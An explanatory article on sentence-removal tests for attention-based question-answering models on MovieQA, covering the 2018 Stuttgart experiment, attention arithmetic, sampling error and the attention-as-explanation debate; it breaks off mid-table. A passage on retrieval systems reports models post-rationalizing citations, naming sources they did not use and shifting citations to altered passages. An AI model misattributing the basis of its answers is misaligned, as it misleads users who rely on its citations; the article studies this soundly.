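# Sentence-removal tests: does a reader model use the evidence sentence that answers a question?

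## Reader models, evidence sentences and the question the test asks

A sentence-removal test checks whether a question-answering model relies on a particular sentence in the text it reads. The experimenter deletes that sentence from each text, asks the same questions again and counts how many answers go wrong. In *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues, 2018), deleting one sentence per plot cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about film plots from about 80% to about 32%. This drop is harder to interpret than it looks, because "relying on a sentence" can mean several things.

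In reading comprehension, a reader model answers a question about a passage using that passage. In the multiple-choice form, the model also receives a short list of candidate answers, one of which is right. It computes a score for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest score counts as its answer. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. The chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 20% with five candidates, so an accuracy of 32% is only 12 points above chance.

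### The film questions

The questions come from *MovieQA* (Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues, 2015), a dataset of 14,944 questions on 408 films. Each question has one right answer and four wrong ones. The dataset also includes video clips, subtitles and scripts, but the 2018 test used only the plot summaries, which fans had written for Wikipedia. The summaries average 35 sentences of about 20 words each. The questions average nine words and the right answers between five and six. Of the questions, 9,848 are for training models, 1,958 for validation (checking a model during development) and 3,138 for the final test. No film appears in more than one group.

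Annotators saw a summary one paragraph at a time. They wrote questions about each paragraph, gave the right answers, and marked the evidence sentences for each question, a "minimal set of sentences" that one could use both to frame the question and to answer it. In a second round, annotators saw the paragraph and the question without the answer. They answered the question afresh and made up four wrong answers, either from misleading facts in the same paragraph or from common sense.

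The evidence is usually a single sentence. Blohm and colleagues report an average of 1.15 evidence sentences per training question and 1.11 per validation question. If every validation question has at least one, at most 11% have more than one. For nearly nine in ten questions, deleting the right sentence out of about 35 therefore removes everything the annotators marked. Other helpful sentences may remain, because the annotators marked sentences that were enough for an answer within the paragraph in front of them, and the procedure did not have them search the rest of the summary for other sentences stating the same fact.

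People find these questions easy when they have the text. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) gave 32 short MovieQA texts to 23 native English speakers, who scored between 93% and 100% depending on the group. People who had to answer without any plot scored fairly close to chance.

The example throughout is the question "Where does Sam marry Rosie?" *A Compare-Aggregate Model for Matching Text Sequences* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) printed it with a two-sentence excerpt from the summary of the last *Lord of the Rings* film, and Blohm and colleagues reused it. In the first sentence, Aragorn becomes King of Gondor, takes Arwen as his queen and bows to Frodo and the other hobbits. The second is "The Hobbits return to the Shire where Sam marries Rosie Cotton." The candidate answers are the Grey Havens,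 Gondor, the Shire, Erebor and Mordor.

The second sentence is the evidence sentence. Without it, the excerpt describes only a coronation in Gondor and no longer mentions the wedding or Rosie. Gondor is the only one of the five listed places still in the excerpt, and it is the wrong answer. Someone relying only on these lines would have no good reason to choose any answer, but might choose Gondor because it is mentioned. Someone who knows Tolkien would still choose the Shire. The sentence that a test deletes is called the target sentence. Here it is also the evidence sentence, but the two may differ in a test that uses the model's own weighting to select the target.

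### Attention

That weighting comes from attention, a technique by which a network combines many pieces of text while giving some more weight than others. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) proposed it for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier systems compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the three researchers suspected that this was a bottleneck. Their system instead does a "soft search" for the parts of the source that are relevant to the next word. The search is soft because the network gives every part some weight rather than selecting some parts and discarding the rest.

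With film plots the parts can be sentences. Tapaswi and colleagues set out the arithmetic for one of their own models. The network turns the question into a vector, does the same for each sentence, and multiplies the question's vector with each sentence's to get a score, which is higher the better the two match. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights:

weight of sentence *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all sentences

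Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose a model scores three sentences against the question about Sam and Rosie: 1 for the coronation in Gondor, 4 for the return to the Shire and 0 for a sentence about a battle. The exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, and their sum is 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, which always add up to one. The return to the Shire scores three points higher than the coronation, so its weight is about twenty times as large.

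The numbers are invented, but such an uneven split is realistic. Sood and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 networks and found almost all of the sentence attention on one sentence.

If we now delete the Shire sentence and leave the other two scores unchanged, the coronation's weight rises from 0.047 to 0.731 and the battle's rises to 0.269, because softmax weights must add up to one even when nothing relevant is left. The network then computes an answer from what remains, most of which is about Gondor.

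### Support, use and necessity

People who say that a model relied on a sentence may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest is support. A sentence supports an answer if someone who reads it can tell that the answer is right. This is a relation between two pieces of text, and one can check it without running a model at all. Use is a claim about cause: the sentence played a part in producing this particular answer. Necessity is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, namely that without the sentence the model would have answered differently. In the Shire example they come apart like this:

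| How the model arrives at "the Shire" | Sentence supports the answer | Model used the sentence | Sentence was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the answer from the Shire sentence, and nothing else would have led there | yes | yes | yes |
| It takes the answer from the Shire sentence, but another sentence repeats the fact | yes | yes | no |
| It has the story from training and draws nothing from the sentence | yes | no | no |

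Each row counts as one right answer. Accuracy depends only on which candidate the model chose, so a model could score 100% on MovieQA by any mixture of the three routes.

The difference between support and use has become a practical matter with systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that supports this answer. The system may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from parametric memory (what the model retained from training) and then attached a document that happened to match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. Because the output, including the citation, is identical in both cases, they call a citation faithful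 only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Checking for support alone won't catch post-rationalization because, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused*, a citation selected after the answer is written agrees with it by construction.

Models do sometimes behave this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved to the altered passage about 14% of the time on two sets of Wikipedia-based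 questions and 9% of the time on a third. Three models with further training that rewarded correct answers were no more faithful overall. An earlier version of the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, which used a different model and scoring method, found a rate of 57% for comparable passages, so the size of the problem is far from settled. Because these experiments track changes in the citation, they show that a model's account of its source can be wrong, but not where the answer came from.

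Work on a related problem suggests that more accurate models are not more likely to be answering for the right reasons. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer and checks whether the model's answer follows from it. A model whose reasoning governs its answer will then get the question wrong. After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, *RFEval* found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which could not be distinguished from zero. Written reasoning differs from a sentence in a passage, but in both cases accuracy doesn't measure how the model reached its answers.

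When a text repeats a fact, a model can use one statement of it without needing that statement. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied this in long illustrated documents, where the same figure may appear in a chart, in the paragraph beside it and again in a summary. One question asks for the peak percentage of voters in a survey who thought a campaign had been dirtier than earlier ones. The answer, 92%, appears in four places on two pages, but the benchmark lists only one of them as the evidence. The researchers first masked only the listed evidence, then every place where they had found the fact. They tested four models, each on questions that it had answered correctly and for which the fact also appeared outside the listed evidence. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of those answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second.

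Those answers depended on the fact but not on that particular statement of it. Neither masking can show which copy the model had read, because any copy would have been enough. A 35-sentence film summary probably contains less repetition than a financial report, but the same reasoning applies. If an answer survives the deletion of a sentence, the sentence was not necessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

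### Erasing part of the input

The practice of deleting part of the input to measure its importance predates the film test. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film reviews and measured each word's importance by the relative change in the log of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. Some words had negative importance. For example, one favourable review told readers to "skip work to see it", and the model assigned the correct label a higher probability when "skip" was removed. They also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a decision. They found redundancy too. In one set of word vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task, but when they removed it and retrained, another became dominant and performance did not drop.

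Blohm and colleagues applied erasure to whole sentences, using the model's attention to select which sentence to remove. To find out whether the model focuses on and uses the most important sentence, they tested whether that sentence was necessary, that is, whether the question became harder without it. They also wanted to know whether the model could still find the right answer, either from subtler cues elsewhere in the plot or by answer elimination, which means rejecting the other candidates instead of finding support for the right one.

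## How the 2018 test was run and what it found

Blohm and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, built their reader model by extending one that Wang and Jiang had published two years earlier. The older model compares individual words of the plot with the words of the question and of a candidate answer, then aggregates the results into one vector, which it uses to score the candidate. It treats the plot as one long string of words, 866 on average for the validation questions, and ignores sentence boundaries. The Stuttgart model compares and aggregates twice, first with the words inside each sentence and then with whole sentences. The second level gives every sentence a weight, which makes the removal test possible.

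Liu, Wu and Lee (2017) had already shown in *Query-based Attention CNN for Text Similarity Map* that attention to both words and sentences helps. Their network scored 77.6% on the MovieQA validation questions, and a version that did not split the plot into sentences scored 66.8%. The network scored 75.1% with attention only to sentences and 72.5% with attention only to words. They also examined the network's attention for one question about Harry Potter and found that the sentence with the most attention contained the answer. The deletion test can be seen as an attempt to check the same thing on a whole dataset, since one example is weak evidence.

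### From words to a score for each answer

The Stuttgart model starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Each vector has 300 numbers, which stay fixed during training. A learned layer then converts each vector into one with fewer numbers, and it can make those numbers smaller for words that matter little.

Attention at the word level takes two lines:

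G = softmax(X^T P)

H = XG

The matrix X has one column for each word of the question, and the matrix P has one for each word of a plot sentence. The product X^T P is a table with a row for each question word and a column for each plot word. Each cell holds the dot product of the two words' vectors, which is large when the words are similar. The softmax turns each column into weights that sum to one. For each plot word, H contains an average of the question's word vectors, weighted towards the words most similar to that plot word.

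As an example with invented numbers, suppose the plot word is "marries", the question is "Where does Sam marry Rosie?", and the dot products of "marries" with the five question words are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 2. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.015 each for "Where" and "does", 0.04 for "Sam", 0.82 for "marry" and 0.11 for "Rosie", so the blend for "marries" is mostly "marry". The model repeats this calculation with each candidate answer in place of the question.

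Next comes the comparison. The network sets each plot word's vector beside its blend and computes two things for every entry, the squared difference and the product. If the word is (0.5, −0.8) and the blend is (0.4, −0.7), the squared differences are 0.01 and 0.01 and the products are 0.20 and 0.56. Small differences and positive products indicate a match. With a blend of (−0.3, 0.6) the squared differences would be 0.64 and 1.96 and both products would be negative. A learned layer takes in both sets of numbers and produces a comparison vector for each plot word. (Blohm and colleagues' text has the blend compared with the question's words, but the blend has one column per plot word, so the columns only line up in Wang and Jiang's version, which is the one described here.)

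Wang and Jiang tried six comparison functions on MovieQA, and the choice mattered a good deal. Differences alone gave 64.9% accuracy on the validation questions, products alone gave 66.4%, and the two together, followed by a learned layer, gave 72.1%. Two functions that were more flexible, leaving the network to learn what counts as a match, both gave 31.6%.

Aggregation turns a sequence of comparison vectors, which may be of any length, into a single vector. Blohm and colleagues built two types of model that differ only in this step:

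- The CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides filters over the sequence. The filters cover one, three or five neighbouring positions, and each responds to a pattern it has learned.
- The RNN-LSTM is a recurrent network with long short-term memory units. It goes through the sequence in order and carries information forward, so that a later position can be interpreted in the light of a much earlier one.

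In both types, the network then keeps only the highest value that each filter or unit reached anywhere in the sequence.

After the word level, the network represents the question, the candidate answer and each plot sentence as one vector each. A sentence's vector depends on the candidate, because it contains the results of comparing the sentence with that candidate. For example, "The Hobbits return to the Shire where Sam marries Rosie Cotton" has a different vector when the network is scoring "the Shire" than when it is scoring "Gondor".

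The sentence level repeats the same steps with sentences in place of words. X is now a single vector, so the softmax has to run across the plot's sentences to distribute any weight. These weights are the sentence attention, and H becomes the question's vector multiplied by each sentence's weight. In the earlier example, the Shire sentence had a weight of 0.936 and the battle sentence 0.017, so the question's vector keeps almost its full size in the comparison with the Shire sentence and less than a fiftieth of it in the comparison with the battle sentence. After a second round of comparison and aggregation, two further layers turn the result into a score for the candidate. The network does all this five times, once per candidate, and a final softmax converts the five scores into probabilities.

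### Reading off which sentence matters most

Blohm and colleagues ranked sentences by relevance scores taken after the sentence-level comparison, one step later than the softmax weights. At that point, each sentence has one set of values from its match with the question and another from its match with a candidate answer, and its relevance score is the average of the two. Sood and colleagues found that nearly all of the attention falls on one sentence, so the exact formula probably makes little difference to which sentence ranks first.

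Which sentence ranks first can depend on which candidate answer's scores are used. A network that wrongly picks Gondor may rank the coronation first by its scores for "Gondor" and the wedding first by its scores for "the Shire". Blohm and colleagues used the model's selected answer to measure how often the evidence sentence ranks first, but used the correct answer in another experiment, in which they exchanged words within the top sentence. They do not specify which they used for the deletion test. The two answers are the same whenever the model is right on the full plot, so the uncertainty affects only the roughly one-fifth of questions that it got wrong.

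### The procedure

The test uses models that have finished training, and nothing is retrained after the deletion. For each model and each question it runs as follows:

1. Give the model the full plot, the question and the five candidate answers.
2. Rank the plot's sentences by relevance score.
3. Delete the target sentence, which is the one at the top of the ranking.
4. Run the same model on the shortened plot, with the same question and candidates.
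5. Mark the new answer right or wrong.

The residual accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly in step 5, not just of those it had answered correctly before.

Blohm and colleagues trained eleven models of each type from different random starting values and kept the nine with the highest validation accuracy. For each type, they report the average accuracy of the nine and the accuracy of an ensemble, in which the nine vote and the most common answer wins. The published code, DigitalPhonetics' *Machine Question Answering with Attention-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacks the models one at a time and stores an accuracy for each. Each model has its own ranking of the sentences, so the sentence removed from a plot can differ from model to model.

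The whole test used the 1,958 validation questions, because the answers to the final test questions are not public. A researcher can only submit predictions to a server and get an accuracy back. The validation questions had already been used to tune the models and to choose nine of the eleven, which could have inflated the models' accuracy on full plots. It does not seem to have done so much, because the ensembles scored slightly higher on the final test questions (82.73% and 85.12%) than on the validation questions (82.58% and 84.37%).

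The procedure only works on a network with a separate sentence level. XLNet, a larger network pretrained on a great deal of other text, later reached 91% on the same validation questions in experiments by Sood and colleagues. It has no sentence level, and its final attention layer gives weights for words and pieces of words, so a removal test on a model like that requires another way to choose the target sentence.

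### Residual accuracy

After the deletion, the nine CNN models averaged 31.59% and the nine RNN-LSTM models 32.61%. The ensembles scored 32.07% and 32.17%.

To turn these into accuracy drops one needs the accuracy on full plots. Blohm and colleagues give it for the ensembles and for the best single model of each type (79.62% for the CNN and 83.14% for the RNN-LSTM), but not for the average of the nine, which is the proper baseline for the averages after deletion. It can be worked out from another of their results. They report how often the evidence sentence ranked first, for all questions and separately for those that the models answered correctly and incorrectly. For the CNN the three figures are 71.45%, 80.86% and 35.73%. The first must be a weighted mean of the other two, where the weight *a* is the share of questions answered correctly:

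71.45 = 80.86*a* + 35.73(1 − *a*)

*a* = (71.45 − 35.73) / (80.86 − 35.73) = 35.72 / 45.13 ≈ 0.791

The nine CNN models averaged about 79.1% on full plots. For the RNN-LSTM, the figures are 71.31%, 79.35% and 34.49%. Subtracting the third from each of the first two gives 36.82 and 44.86 points, a ratio of about 82.1%.

This equation is exact for a single model but only approximate for averages over nine, so the derived averages are worth checking. Each must be lower than the accuracy of the best single model, and both are. Another experiment gives a rough lower limit. Blohm and colleagues replaced common words in a quarter of the questions with synonyms, and the models then averaged 78.74% and 81.53%. Unless the synonyms made the questions easier, the averages with the original wording were at least that high. The range between the two limits is less than one point for the CNN and less than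 two for the RNN-LSTM, and the derived averages fall within it.

| | CNN | RNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models, full plots (derived) | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Average of nine models, after deletion | 31.59% | 32.61% |
| Accuracy drop, average | 48 points | 49 points |
| Ensemble, full plots | 82.58% | 84.37% |
| Ensemble, after deletion | 32.07% | 32.17% |
| Accuracy drop, ensemble | 51 points | 52 points |

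For an average CNN model, a drop of 48 points means about 930 fewer right answers out of 1,958. This figure is net of any answers that changed from wrong to right, which could happen, for instance, where the model had put most of its attention on a misleading sentence. Blohm and colleagues do not report how many did. The share of the CNN's original right answers that stayed right after the deletion is therefore between 14%, if every wrong answer became right, and 40%, if none did. It is probably much nearer to 40%, since losing a sentence is unlikely to correct most of a model's mistakes.

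The CNN's score fell from 59 points above the chance level of 20% to just under 12 points above it, and the RNN-LSTM's fell from 62 to just under 13. Both models lost about four fifths of their advantage over guessing.

The residual accuracy is also very close to the 31.6% that Wang and Jiang's two unsuccessful comparison functions scored on the same questions. Those networks had the full plot but had apparently not learned to match it with the question. The similarity may be a coincidence, or a network of this kind may score about 32% on MovieQA when it can't use anything in the plot. If the second explanation is right, most of the residual accuracy has little to do with the remaining sentences.

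On full plots, voting adds between two and three and a half points to the average model's score, because the models make partly different mistakes and the others outvote the one that is wrong. After the deletion, voting adds half a point for the CNN and lowers the RNN-LSTM's score by nearly half a point. If nine models each had an independent 32% chance of being right on every question, and the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other four candidates, voting would get nearly half of the questions right. The real ensembles stay at 32%, so the remaining right answers must be concentrated on certain questions that most of the models get right, while most of the models are wrong on the rest.

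### Sampling error and the comparison of the two networks

The 1,958 questions are a sample of the questions that someone could ask about film plots, and another sample would have given slightly different percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the size of this effect. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

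√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.316 and *n* = 1,958, the standard error is 0.0105, or about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the CNN's residual accuracy lies between roughly 29.5% and 33.7%.

The formula is meant for independent questions, and these are not quite independent. Tapaswi and colleagues report that the validation questions come from only 56 films, or about 35 questions per film. If one summary is confusingly written, a model may do badly on all the questions about that film. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three other sets of grouped questions, and the corrected values were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large as the simple ones. The same correction for the deletion test requires the result for each question, so it can't be made from the published totals.

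On the other hand, the formula is for a single model, and the average of nine is steadier because the effects of their random starting points partly cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation in a model's answers to given questions from variation due to the choice of questions, and points out that averaging reduces only the first. All nine models were tested on the same 56 films, so averaging their results does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of films.

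None of this changes the main result, because even with a standard error of three points, a 48-point drop is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

It does matter for comparing the networks. After the deletion, the average RNN-LSTM model is one point ahead of the average CNN model, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.5 points if the two results were independent. Both types answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise because a hard question tends to lower both scores. But by Miller's formula for paired results, a one-point difference would be statistically significant only if the two types' scores had a correlation of nearly 0.9 across questions, even without correcting for questions about the same film. The ensembles' residual accuracies differ by only a tenth of a point, or two questions.

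So there is no good evidence that either type of model copes better with losing the sentence. The RNN-LSTM's accuracy drops by a point or two more, but only because it started higher. Blohm and colleagues found that its advantage on full plots was statistically significant, and the RNN-LSTM also held up better when they added distracting sentences. The advantage almost disappears once the top sentence is removed, which suggests that the RNN-LSTM was better at using that sentence.

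### The conclusion Blohm and colleagues drew

The first of Blohm and colleagues' two questions was whether the model focuses on the most important sentence. They write that the large decrease "proves that the model indeed focuses on the correct sentence", meaning the evidence sentence.

On the second question, whether the model can still find the right answer without that sentence, they report only that the models could "sometimes" do so because other sentences in the plot provided context. They give no count and do not say whether the models reached any of these answers by elimination. For comparison, one of the researchers answered 20 questions with the evidence sentence removed and got 55% right.

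The 2018 test does not prove that the model uses the evidence sentence. It deletes whichever sentence the model ranks first, and Blohm and colleagues' figures show that this is the evidence sentence for only about 71% of the questions. The drop in accuracy therefore combines cases where the test removed the evidence sentence with cases where it removed a different one, and the researchers do not report the two separately.

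They also report no run in which they deleted a random sentence. Deleting a sentence can do some harm whatever the sentence says. The CNN's wider filters cover three or five neighbouring sentences, so a gap changes what they respond to on either side of it, and in the RNN-LSTM it changes everything that comes after. Random deletion would have been an easy way to measure this effect. With about 35 sentences in a plot and 1.11 evidence sentences per question, it would hit the evidence only about 3% of the time, so accuracy should hardly move if deletion is otherwise harmless. That is probably what would have happened, given how little weight these networks put on most sentences.

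The omission is easier to understand given that Blohm and colleagues presented the experiment as one of several adversarial attacks, which are changes to the input meant to make a model fail. An attack succeeds if accuracy falls, so judging its success doesn't require a comparison with a harmless change, but explaining why accuracy fell does.

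## Whether the highest-attention sentence is the evidence sentence

Blohm and colleagues' networks ranked an evidence sentence first for about 71% of the questions, far more often than a random ranking would. The networks had clearly learned to find the right part of the plot, but for the other questions the test did not remove the evidence.

Agreement was much more common when the model was right: for the CNN, 81% on the questions it answered correctly and 36% on those it got wrong. Combined with the average accuracies on full plots, the overlap figures divide the questions into four groups:

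| Share of all questions | CNN | RNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, evidence sentence ranked first | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| Right answer, another sentence ranked first | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Wrong answer, evidence sentence ranked first | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Wrong answer, another sentence ranked first | 13.4% | 11.7% |

When the evidence sentence ranked first, the CNN was right 90% of the time, compared with 53% when another sentence ranked first. For the RNN-LSTM, the figures are 91% and 59%. Blohm and colleagues call identifying the relevant sentences "an important success factor", and it probably is, but this comparison may overstate its importance. They ranked the sentences relative to the answer the model selected, so a wrong answer can move the evidence sentence out of first place. The low 36% is therefore partly a result of the errors rather than their cause.

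Still, 53% is well above the 20% expected by chance. In many of the cases where no annotator had marked the highest-attention sentence, that sentence may still have supported the answer.

### How much of the drop came from deleting evidence

The four groups make it possible to set a lower limit on the effect of deleting the evidence sentence itself. The average CNN model lost a net 47.56 points. Suppose that every right answer in the group where another sentence ranked first became wrong, which is the most that group could contribute. The rest of the drop must then come from questions that the model had answered correctly with the evidence sentence on top:

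47.56 − 15.15 = 32.41 points

That is 51% of the 64 points in the group. For the RNN-LSTM, the same subtraction gives 49.47 − 16.95 = 32.52 points, or 50% of 65.13. So when an average model answered correctly and ranked the evidence sentence first, deleting that sentence made its answer wrong at least half the time.

The true share is probably higher. It would be 74% for the CNN and 76% for the RNN-LSTM if deleting a non-evidence sentence never made a right answer wrong, and no wrong answer became right. If some wrong answers did become right, the share would be higher still, because the model must have lost more right answers to produce the same net drop. All these shares include any harm caused by deleting a sentence, regardless of what it says.

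The calculation treats the nine models as one model with their average figures, which should introduce an error of no more than a fraction of a point. It also counts the highest-attention sentence as evidence if it is any of the question's evidence sentences. A few questions have two or more evidence sentences, so deleting the top one leaves the others in place.

A further assumption is that the test deleted the same sentence that counted towards the overlap. Blohm and colleagues don't say whether they used the selected answer or the correct one to choose the deleted sentence. According to the instructions that DigitalPhonetics published with the code, the same script runs both the deletion and the word-exchange attack, which used the correct answer. This suggests that the deletion also used the correct answer, although the instructions mention only the "most attended sentence".

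The lower limit holds under either choice, because the two can differ only on questions that the model got wrong, where deleting a sentence can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

The 71% measures agreement between attention and annotators. It doesn't measure whether attention picks out the text that affects the network's output, which researchers disagreed about sharply in 2019.

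Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains an output, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They trained networks on film reviews, news, medical records and two sets of questions about texts, and found that neither held consistently.

To check the first, they deleted each word in turn, measured how much the output changed, and compared the ranking of words by that change with the ranking by attention. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.20 on questions about CNN news articles, so about 60% of pairs were in the same order. On bAbI, a set of artificial stories, it averaged 0.16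 for questions that depend on one statement, −0.01 for two and 0.26 for three.

These figures are low, but tau weights every pair of words equally, and in most pairs neither word matters much to the answer. A removal test only requires the top-ranked item to be correct, and two rankings could put the same word first and still have a tau near zero.

The low correlations come from recurrent networks, which read the text in order before applying attention. The vector at each position in such a network already contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on a position partly reflects those words as well as the word there. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and the effect of deletion was about 0.375 higher on average, though these networks were much worse at answering questions. The Stuttgart networks build each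 sentence's vector from that sentence alone and combine sentences only after the sentence attention, so their sentence weights should be a better guide to the effect of deletion than the word weights in Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks.

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" gave the same output. Such alternatives were easy to find for most of the datasets. One exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are precise indicators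 of the disease. A film question with one evidence sentence is more like the diabetes records than like a review, which usually has several words that indicate its verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with a component learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set them from outside, separately for each text. Other weights can also exist without disqualifying the original ones, since attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. An average review in the data has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single number, so many different weightings unsurprisingly give the same result. They added that shuffling was much less successful on the CNN news questions, which have more possible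 answers.

They also proposed checking first whether a network needs attention at all. When they forced all weights to be equal, the F1 score for telling business news from world news barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Where equal weights do just as well, we can infer little from the learned weights. Blohm and colleagues report no run with equal weights, but their best CNN without a sentence level scored 76.51% on full plots, against 79.62% with one. The sentence level therefore adds about three points, and most of the accuracy comes from matching words.

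In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights from a trained recurrent network to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while giving the same predictions. On long film reviews, the three scores were 0.863, 0.905 and 0.700. The learned weights thus helped a different network identify which words mattered, and the alternatives mostly did not. All of these experiments used two-class classification, so the reply leaves question answering largely untested.

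### Removing the top sentence in classification

The experiment closest to the film test is in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by Serrano and Smith (2019). Their main networks, like the Stuttgart ones, apply attention first to words and then to sentences. The networks assigned each text to one of five or ten classes, predicting either the topic of a Yahoo Answers question or the star rating of an IMDB, Amazon or Yelp review.

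For each text, Serrano and Smith set the highest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recorded whether the network's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen sentence, a comparison the 2018 test lacked. Removing the top sentence changed 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset, while removing a random one changed about 2% to 5%. Attention was therefore better than chance at finding sentences that affected the decision. In 84% to 90% of cases, though, neither removal changed the decision.

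Serrano and Smith also ranked the attention weights by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. They removed weights from the top of each ranking until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models, removing weights in gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

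On MovieQA, by contrast, deleting the top sentence made at least 60% of the average CNN model's correct answers wrong. Much of the difference must come from the task. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sports may contain several sentences that each suffice to identify the topic. Likewise, a reviewer who hated a film usually says so more than once. But in the excerpt about Sam and Rosie, only one sentence states where they marry, and the sentences about Gondor don't give that information.

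The attention was also distributed differently. Serrano and Smith found that the effect of removing a sentence rose clearly only when its weight was far above the other sentence's, and Sood and colleagues found such large gaps in the film networks. Serrano and Smith also removed only the sentence's attention weight, whereas Blohm and colleagues deleted the sentence before the network read the plot. Serrano and Smith's recurrent networks had already passed information between neighbouring sentences, so some of the removed sentence's content could survive in its neighbours' vectors.

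The dispute matters less for a removal test than for a coloured heat map presented as an explanation. The test uses attention only to choose which sentence to remove, then measures how accuracy changes. If attention is a noisy guide, the test will sometimes remove a sentence that makes no difference, and accuracy will drop less than it could have. If accuracy still drops a lot, deletion caused the drop, however the sentence was chosen. A small drop could mean either that the answers did not depend on any one sentence or that the test removed the wrong one.

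### Comparing attention with human reading

People answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so one might expect a good reader model to focus on the same text as they do. Sood and colleagues tested this by recording the eye movements of their 23 readers. They chose 16 texts with questions that most of the Stuttgart-type networks got right and 16 with questions that most got wrong. For the comparison, they used only sessions in which people could see the text, the question and the five candidate answers together.

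They counted how often a reader looked at each word and scaled the counts to sum to one, as attention weights do. They then compared the human and network distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They compared word attention because the sentence attention was too concentrated to be useful.

For the two older types of network, attention was closer to human gaze on questions that more of the nine models answered correctly. The rank correlation between the number of correct models and the divergence of attention from gaze was −0.73 for the LSTM and −0.72 for the CNN. For XLNet, the more accurate pretrained network, it was −0.16, which is not statistically significant.

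The XLNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the XLNet models' success varied too little for similarity to correlate with it. Sood and colleagues chose texts so that the older networks would succeed on half and fail on the other half, but the XLNet models answered correctly on almost all of them. A direct comparison of the networks' attention is more informative. XLNet's attention was significantly further from human gaze than the LSTM's, although XLNet answered more accurately. The difference between XLNet and the CNN was not significant. A network can evidently answer these questions well without distributing its attention as people do.

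Gaze is also an imperfect guide to the evidence, because people look longer at words and passages that are hard to process, and these may not contain the answer.

### Highest attention with many heads and layers

XLNet is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and it has no single set of attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for each token (a word or a piece of one). The XLNet that Sood and colleagues used has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 sets of weights per token. To get one distribution, they used only the last layer, took the largest weight in each token's set and rescaled the results. Another method might have given a different degree of similarity to human readers.

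Different attention heads can give the most weight to completely different parts of a text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, using a report of an American football game. While the model generated its answer, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, gave high weights to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

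The obvious remedy is to average over all heads and layers, but this can select the wrong sentence. Suppose that a model has three heads and that only head A affects the answer to the question about Sam and Rosie. With invented weights:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the Shire | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
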